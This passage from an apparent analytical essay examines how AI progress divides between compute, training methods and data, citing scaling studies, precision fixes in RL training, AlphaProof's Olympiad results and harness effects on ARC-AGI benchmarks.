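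Jang traces the fault to the scoring rules used in training. At the end of a game, human players agree which surrounded stones are dead and remove them. Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judgement, count every stone that has not been captured. A value function trained on those results can learn that dead stones are worth points. Even with adequate search, network and compute, the program would still misjudge positions that a competent amateur understands.

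Jang thinks that enough compute eventually makes most algorithmic details irrelevant, but that at any given time researchers have to know how much the available compute can do. He suspects that many techniques for saving compute are partly redundant with one another, and that each helps less as hardware improves. His own project is consistent with this view, but one unfinished Go program isn't enough to confirm it.

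### When a larger network helps

In language modelling, a larger network trained on enough text reliably has a lower loss, but in reinforcement learning a larger network doesn't reliably do better. In *Simple, Good, Fast*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) built a deliberately simple world model called SGF for the Atari 100k test, then enlarged its parts one at a time. In the table, the "projector" is a network that helps train the internal representation, and the "transition network" predicts the next internal state. The parameter counts and scores are from their tests on five games.

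| Version | Boxing | Breakout | Kung Fu Master | Ms. Pacman | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 | 42.2 | 22,626 | 1,134 | 14.8 |
| Projector of 88 million parameters instead of 9.5 million | 79.1 | 23.7 | 22,481 | 1,176 | 6.7 |
| Transition network of 71.3 million instead of 5.2 million | 82.9 | 27.1 | 23,779 | 1,209 | 13.5 |
| Policy and value networks of 8.4 million instead of 0.5 million | 77.9 | 29.7 | 17,628 | 788 | 1.7 |
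| Four times as much training on the same play | 64.1 | 29.0 | 14,036 | 572 | 13.3 |

The larger versions mostly score lower, but many of the differences are too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Each entry is the average of five runs. In a separate set of ten runs, the original program's Breakout scores had a standard deviation of 37.6, so a gap of 15 points between two five-run averages is well under one standard error. The same program, unchanged, averaged 42.2 in one set of runs and 50.7 in the other. The table is good evidence that increasing the program's size brought no large benefit, but much weaker evidence that it lowered scores.

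Small choices in training had far larger effects. SGF randomly shifts each image by a few pixels and varies its brightness so that the network can't rely on exact pixel values. Robine and colleagues found that without this step, the Boxing score fell from 83.4 to 1.6 and the program did no better than random play in Pong.

There are good reasons to expect a larger network to help less reliably here than in language modelling. A language model's target, the next word, stays the same throughout training. A value network learns partly from its own estimates of later situations, so an error in one estimate becomes part of the target for another. A larger network can fit those errors more closely. The data also change as the policy changes, and a network that has fitted its early experience too well may be slow to learn from what comes later. With only two hours of play to learn from, the network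 is also prone to ordinary overfitting. The drop in Boxing when SGF trained for four times as long fits this explanation, and BBF's resets are meant to prevent such drops.

Several research groups have found training methods that make larger networks worthwhile. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the value network of a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies. It combined the extra size with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, and strong regularisation, which discourages overfitting. The resulting program outperformed the leading alternatives, including those with learned world models, across 40 tasks. It was also the first program without a world model to come close to the best possible performance on the hardest walking tasks. However, SGF already used layer normalisation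 throughout, so layer normalisation alone doesn't ensure that a larger network will help.

Making networks deeper can also improve results. Most reinforcement-learning networks have two to five layers. Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to make simulated bodies reach given goals, without rewards or demonstrations. Performance rose 2- to 50-fold depending on the task, often in sudden jumps at a certain depth. A simulated human with a shallower network threw itself towards the goal. With a deeper network it learned to walk there, and with a still deeper one it learned to get over walls.

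Wang and colleagues' very deep networks needed layer normalisation and residual connections to train at all, but the learning task probably mattered too. The program learns to tell which future situations followed from an action and which came from other attempts. This is a classification problem with fixed answers, much closer to predicting the next word than to predicting a value estimate that keeps changing during training. Wang and colleagues saw little benefit from depth with ordinary value-learning algorithms. This suggests that some reinforcement learning tasks scale badly because of how researchers pose them, and that a different training objective can make larger networks useful.

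Value learning can also follow regular scaling curves when its settings change along with its scale. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied the number of network updates a program makes per action. More updates reduce the data the program needs but require more compute, and they also change which batch size and learning rate work best. The researchers estimated these relationships in small runs and could then predict how much data and compute larger runs would need. A researcher who increased the number of updates but kept the original settings might well have concluded that the method didn't scale.

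### Ceilings and speed in language-model training

For language models, the most systematic study of these questions is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training a network with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured the share of answers it got right on problems held back from training. They fitted each training run with the curve

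R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Unlike the power law for a language model's loss, this curve flattens out, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

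Two hypothetical training methods show why a method's ceiling should be considered separately from its speed. Both start at 0.20. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.52, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.61, with C_mid at 3,000 GPU-hours and B at 1.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

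If one training method is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours but another has a higher performance ceiling, a laboratory that tested both only to that point would choose the first, and no later increase in compute would make up for that choice. Khatri and colleagues report real cases in which the method that looks better in a small run has the lower ceiling.

Most of the details they tested changed mainly the speed. These included how to average errors over answers of different lengths, how to normalise the advantages in a method like GRPO, which questions to leave out as training went on, and how to let the network write new answers while it is still learning from old ones. Other choices raised the ceiling:

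- a different loss function, which limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a lot but continues to learn from them, where a popular variant of GRPO ignores them;
- larger batches of questions;
- longer answers, which slowed the early part of training but led to a higher final score;
- more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer;
- a larger network, which passed the 8-billion-parameter network's performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

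Some of these changes increase scale and others are pure engineering, but both kinds affect the ceiling on performance, which depends on the method and the size of the network. Adding compute alone only moves a training run along its curve. The claim that scaling is enough can therefore be judged only for a particular method.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL and trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. This makes reinforcement learning for language models look more like pretraining, where developers can test a method in small runs before a large one. But the prediction extended only to twice the compute used for the fit, on problems of the same type as the training set. The estimated ceilings also carry an uncertainty of about 0.02, so small differences between methods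 are unreliable. Developers can't estimate the ceiling from a run that has not begun to level off, because a high ceiling with slow progress and a lower one with fast progress fit the early points about equally well.

### When generation and training disagree

The more precise last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing a mismatch between two pieces of software. The network, the data and the learning rule stayed the same.

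Developers usually run one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The learning rule assumes that the answers come from the network being trained, which is only approximately true because of these differences.

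The differences are tiny for one token but build up over a long answer. If the two programs disagree at random by about 1 percent on each of 8,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole answer will typically differ by a factor of about 2.4. Training rules in the PPO family compare old and new probabilities to set the size of each update, so this rounding error can have the same effect as a real change in the policy. The update may then ignore useful tokens or give others too much weight. In bad cases, training becomes unstable and the score collapses.

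The Chinese company MiniMax encountered the problem while training its M1 reasoning model in 2025. Its researchers found that the two programs' probabilities, which should have been almost identical, differed and that rewards had not grown as expected. They traced most of the error to the last layer, which turns the network's internal values into probabilities for every possible token. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities above 0.99. Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix and measured its effect on the ceiling.

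In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) correct the learning rule instead. They weight each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's, and cap the ratio so that a few extreme values don't dominate. This accounts for the answers coming from a slightly different policy, but it doesn't remove the mismatch.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for a simpler remedy in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Most developers use a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent very large and very small numbers but rounds each one to within about 0.4 percent. FP16, an older format of the same length, covers a narrower range but rounds to within about 0.05 percent. Switching both programs to FP16 takes a few lines of code. In their experiments, the switch nearly removed the mismatch, made training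 more stable and improved final scores across several algorithms. Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress would count a gain like this as a better method, even though the algorithm itself is unchanged.

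## Dividing past progress between compute and methods

Chess suggests a direct way to separate better programs from faster computers. A researcher can run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one, then compare all four combinations. Suppose the Elo ratings came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,400 |
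| New program | 2,500 | 3,200 |

The two changes together add 1,200 points. The new program adds 500 points on the old computer and 800 on the new one, so its share of the progress is 42 percent if the researcher counts the program first and 67 percent if the researcher counts the computer first. The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, averages over both orders and gives the program 650 points and the computer 550. This is a reasonable convention, but 300 points of the gain appear only when both changes are made, as in ablations of interdependent parts.

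*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a real test of this kind for SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a large logical formula. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, so programs and hardware had contributed about equally. The split varies with the problem. In linear programming, a standard kind of planning problem, better programs gave a 9-fold speed-up between about 2001 and 2020, while better hardware gave a 20-fold speed-up. For a harder variety, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, better programs gave a 50-fold speed-up.

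The test is harder to run on a system that learns. Running a 2012 method on 2023 hardware means retraining it with more compute than anyone had in 2012, which would be very expensive at full scale. Most estimates for language models are therefore statistical.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted the loss with an equation of the form

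L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the date in years. The first term is the error that comes from a network of limited size, and the second the error from limited text. Any improvement over time that size and text don't explain goes into the two exponential factors, which stand for better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth left over after they have counted labour and capital.

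By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. A result that took 10²¹ operations in 2020 would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ three years later, a nearly 20-fold reduction. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a three-year reduction of between about 6-fold and 256-fold.

By extrapolation, better methods from 2014 to 2023 were worth about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the reduction in error from one system to another between scale (larger networks and datasets) and better methods. Scale accounts for 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 95 percent of the improvement from an early transformer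 in 2018 to GPT-2 a year later.

These shares cover only the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues excluded fine-tuning, written-out reasoning and search, so their result doesn't measure how much search or learned values contributed. For reinforcement learning, they cite Dorner's (2021) estimate that the experience a program needs to reach a given level of performance halved every 5 to 18 months, partly because of world models and extra training signals. EfficientZero continued that trend.

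The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the equation cannot separate the effect of budgets from the effect of methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article whose author worked on the 2024 study, accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

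### Why later estimates disagree

Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 language models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, as the expected result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' ratings. Models that never took the same benchmark can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The paper then estimates how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the increase to better methods.

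The result depends heavily on that first step. Suppose capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by 0.4 units a year. If ten times the compute adds 0.5 units, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6. If ten times the compute adds only 0.3 units, the figure is about 22. The same methods therefore look more valuable when extra compute adds less capability. The paper's value for the gain from ten times the compute came from only 12 networks, all in Meta's Llama series.

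The second estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least training compute that had reached that level by each date, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that requirement fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

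| Estimate | Yearly saving in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, text prediction only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, the author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The figures come from Epoch AI's article, which gives a wider range for the 2024 study after a recalculation with updated data. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the last two are 80 percent confidence ranges based on personal judgement, but they overlap so much that the central figures conflict less than they seem to.

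Much of the remaining difference comes from what each study measures. Scher measures catch-up, or how fast later developers reach a level that others have already reached. Later developers can train on the earlier system's answers, and the usual accounts leave out the compute that produced those answers. DistilBERT, an early distilled network, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger teacher to learn from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast better methods move the frontier. Recent systems also reason at length before answering, and a count of training compute alone leaves out the compute used for that reasoning.

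An inefficient starting model can also inflate the rate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first system in Scher's data to reach one level of the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but nobody thinks methods improved tenfold in that week. When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were driving the result, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

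The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.67 months. The first rate is about 3-fold a year and the second about 250,000-fold. Only the newest methods could reach 88 percent, so the second estimate is based on a short burst of improvement just after that level became reachable. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed for an older level of accuracy, but warned that this might be a serious underestimate because it ignores the progress that first made new abilities possible.

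Agreement between estimates can mislead for the same reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) compares three sources that put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished system, which he thinks fell mainly because of distillation.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates assume that better methods provide the same multiplier for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs, in effect running the chess test on small language models.

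They first took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than 2-fold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from the older LSTM design (a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time), would give a total of 21.7-fold. All the changes together gave only 7.9-fold, so some of their gains overlapped.

The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling cut it by a further factor of 3.7. This move corrected developers' practice of making networks too large for the amount of text they trained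 on, an inefficiency that grew with training budgets. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of about 2.6.

The total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions gave a gain of about 20-fold, less than a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law. Much of what earlier studies recorded as a stream of new ideas may therefore have been the effect of two ideas and rapidly growing compute.

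*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this to an extreme in a simple formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) supposes that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the available methods. Start with both at 10, so that C is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Raising T to 100 brings C to 1,000, and raising both brings it to 10,000. Better methods are worth nothing before the compute arrives and a factor of 10 afterwards. The Shapley value would give compute three-quarters of the logarithmic gain and methods one-quarter, but a developer who skipped either would have missed at least nine-tenths of the final capability.

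The rate of progress then depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers trained with ever more compute, each using a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress is zero if those are the baseline.

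The paper's extrapolation deserves caution because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach budgets about five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI's article cites an earlier version of the paper, which gave a total gain above 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations. The current version gives 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²². The smaller budget explains part of the drop, but the total is sensitive to how far the researchers extend the curves. Gundlach and colleagues also say that careful tuning might have made large LSTMs more competitive, since few people have tried to scale them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their evidence against a constant multiplier conclusive, which is too strong for experiments this small.

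It also raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing. If so, researchers might have invented different methods with slower growth in compute, and subtracting compute's contribution from past progress would not show what those methods would have achieved.

### Data as a third source

In the statistical studies, better methods include better training text, because a cleaner dataset also lowers the loss without more compute. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the supposed algorithmic gain comes from better data. He sees signs that true algorithmic gains, such as new attention designs and reinforcement learning, have begun to matter more. But he attributes part of reinforcement learning's success to data too, since it became practical only once pretrained networks could solve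 some problems by chance.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, goes further and describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, since the network learns from its own attempts that pass a verifier. He thinks the network needs the worked examples that developers buy from experts to get its first successes. The best open systems trail the best closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch's estimate. Rivals can collect a system's answers through its public interface but can't copy its training techniques that way, so Patel infers from the short lag that data must be the main driver of progress.

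That inference is weaker than the rest of his case. Answers copied from a leading system benefit from whatever made that system good, including better algorithms. And if attempts selected by a verifier count as data, then the moves that tree search selected for AlphaGo Zero's training count too. Calling these outputs "data" doesn't settle how much credit should go to the process that produced them.

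A later experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separates the two more cleanly. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained networks on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the newest was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

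Patel and Han describe the recipe and data gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Their figures suggest more overlap when the gains are measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but changing both together gives 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

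The experiment is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' account. Its 2019 baseline, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison left out the change they found most valuable, the move to transformers. The small scale may also favour better data, because a small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may gain more from a bigger, less selective collection. Patel and Han think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and reducing memory use. An experiment with small networks would show almost none of that benefit.

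### How much data people need

Patel argues more broadly that AI systems still learn far less from each example than people do. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He would expect this gap to have narrowed more if methods had improved as much as the efficiency estimates imply.

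A common reply is that the comparison ignores what people have already learned. The teenager learning to drive already has sixteen years' experience of objects, movement and other people's intentions. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much such knowledge matters by making the ladders, enemies and platforms in a simple video game unrecognisable. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original version and more than twenty to finish the altered one, although the underlying game was the same. A trained language model can also learn quickly by drawing on what it has already learned, for instance by using an unfamiliar notation after a single example.

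Counting what children see also changes the totals. The optic nerve carries perhaps 10 million bits a second, which comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age twelve, with a small allowance for the second eye. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a fifteenth as much. The estimate is rough, and much of what a child sees is repetitive.

Patel answers that people born blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence, so the volume of sight and sound can't explain much. He also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and the largest networks take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied good learning rules and rewards, but those would still count as better methods. His strongest point is that after pretraining, a network trained on most of the internet still needs large numbers of expert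 examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up another programming language.

Byrnes similarly objects that nobody has an algorithm that could spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive a real car in thirty hours. Those who think prior learning explains most of the gap accept that some methods are missing, especially for learning continuously with a world model. They also suspect that a network capable of this would be too large for a car's computer.

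Larger networks learn more from each example, but probably not enough to close the gap alone. In the Chinchilla scaling law, limited size and limited data add separate amounts to the loss. With the published exponents, a network trained for the best use of compute could grow without limit and still need about a ninth of its data to reach the same loss. Patel rounds this to a tenth. Leading systems are further from that limit than he assumes, because developers train them on up to 100 times more text than the law recommends for their size, to make them cheaper to run. For a system trained on 100 times the recommended text, unlimited size would reduce the data needed about 140-fold, while the gap in words is between 100,000-fold and a million-fold.

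World models and repeated learning from stored experience can reduce the data needed further, as EfficientZero did with two hours of play per game. Byrnes thinks we can learn little about human efficiency from such results, since a program that revisits each moment hundreds of times has arguably had far more than two hours of experience. Either way, these methods let an engineer with scarce data use less of it, but they require more computation.

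## Case reports from harder tasks

Statistical estimates of past progress mostly leave out systems that combine a language model with search, a value function or a verifier. Reports on these systems are less rigorous than ablations because developers rarely hold compute and training data fixed, but the reports cover much harder tasks than board games.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that applies the AlphaZero method to mathematical proof. It works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user proves a theorem by applying *tactics*, short commands that each change what is left to prove. One tactic might split "P and Q" into two separate goals, and another might finish a goal by arithmetic. Lean runs each tactic, rejects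 it if it is invalid, and shows the goals that remain. Lean therefore gives AlphaProof a perfect simulator and a reliable check on the result, both of which AlphaZero had in Go.

AlphaProof uses a transformer with 3 billion parameters that takes the current goals as input and outputs both the policy and the value. The policy proposes tactics as text. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so the value estimates how many steps the proof still needs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof uses the value of the hardest part and prioritizes that part in the search. This keeps it from working on the easy half of a proof when the other half may be impossible.

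AlphaProof uses a version of PUCT to choose its path through the search tree. To make the rule work with text, it samples a set of tactics at each position and treats them as the available moves. It merges tactics that leave Lean in the same state, even if they are written differently. It also samples more tactics at positions it visits often, so it can still find steps missing from the first sample. Merging has no reliable equivalent in ordinary language because no program can tell for certain whether two paragraphs leave a problem in the same state.

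AlphaProof needed many different problems to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning itself. Before either stage, the network had learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human proofs. AlphaProof therefore resembles the first AlphaGo, which also started from human examples, more than AlphaZero.

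For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the question. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof's network then trains on these variants and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time. The table shows results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

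| Method | Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solves many more problems than search alone, but it also uses far more compute. On the Olympiad problems, 360 times as much search adds 10.5 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 12 TPU-hours of search to 500 TPU-days of training on variants takes 1,000 times as much compute and adds 14.6 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase, so the two methods gain similar amounts from added compute. Training on variants would look better if search stops helping after 12 TPU-hours, but the table doesn't include longer searches.

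Ordinary training also made search more productive. The finished network solved about 30 percent of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. AlphaProof therefore resembles Snell and colleagues' language models more than Jones's Hex programs, in which extra search could make up for less training.

### From formal proofs to ordinary language

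The Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. For these, Gemini guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. It disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 percent to another, but only 7 percent to the hardest problem in the contest.

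AlphaProof went on to prove that problem, which only five human contestants solved, and two others. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants, far longer than contestants had. Together with the solution to the geometry problem, these proofs gave the two programs 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Google DeepMind (2024) said in announcing the result that AI systems still struggled with general mathematics because of limits in their reasoning skills and training data.

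Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI system scored similarly, according to the online essay *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Both systems worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, but people had to read the proofs to check them.

This comparison is loose because the two contests had different problems. The 2024 systems also missed gold by only one point, so the change of medal may reflect a small difference in ability. AlphaProof's results suggest that ordinary language would help most in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. With the full 500 TPU-days, AlphaProof solved 20.3 percent of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7 percent in number theory and 72.6 percent in algebra. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems in 2024.

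Combinatorics is also hard to translate into Lean. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the automatic translator correctly translated 81.3 percent of the algebra problems and 33.3 percent of the combinatorics problems. Experts needed more than a day to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on. But experts translated the problems AlphaProof was tested on, so combinatorics may simply be harder to prove in Lean.

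### Composed systems and the models that pass them

The Olympiad results fit a pattern in which a system with several specialised parts takes the lead and a newer general model then passes it. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, shows this pattern more clearly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the test.

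*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a program that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three commercial language models. Some answers come from presenting the puzzle as text, some from presenting it as an image, and some from asking for code that performs the transformation. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as a verifier, then read all the reasoning side by side and choose the final answers. Land calls this search, but the program has no tree and no trained value function.

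A verifier is useful here because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On the public puzzles, the judges got 7 more of the 167 test grids right than a majority vote would have. Land also found that telling the models how to reason, or having them refine an earlier answer, made the attempts more alike and lowered the score.

In results announced on 3 February 2026, Land's program scored 72.9 percent on non-public puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per puzzle, so the program gained 20 points for about 20 times the cost. Later that month, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent.

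Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar pattern. Google's AI co-mathematician, a composed system, scored 48 percent in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* also reports the Astra figure. However, Astra was tested on a corrected version of the problem set. A system gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

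Newer general models would catch up with older composed systems even if the advantage of composition never shrank, so this pattern doesn't show that scale makes composed systems obsolete. Suppose that general models gain 20 points every six months and that a good harness adds another 20 to any of them. Each composed system would lead for six months until a newer model caught up, but a harness would still add 20 points to the newer model. Search likewise kept most of its value as chess networks improved from AlphaZero to Leela.

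Running the old harness on the new model would show whether the advantage over a single model persists. Land expects it to narrow as models improve. On ARC-AGI-2 it is almost certain to narrow, because a model that already scores 92.5 percent has only 7.5 points left to gain.

The pattern also doesn't show that scale produced the better models. Their developers don't publish network size, training data or compute, so outsiders can't tell how much the method changed. Developers may have used search or learned verifiers to select training examples, and a product that looks like one model may generate many attempts and choose among them. Prices suggest that something like this was already happening. The preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think in Land's comparison cost $77.16 per puzzle, about 40 times as much as GPT-5.2 and twice as much as Land's program. It scored only 45.1 percent, so spending alone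 can't explain the later jump to 84.6 percent. The results do show that users can now reach such scores without assembling the parts themselves.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness made a large difference on this test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The costs are for the whole test, to the nearest thousand dollars.

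| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The Provider Adapter setup also cost slightly less.

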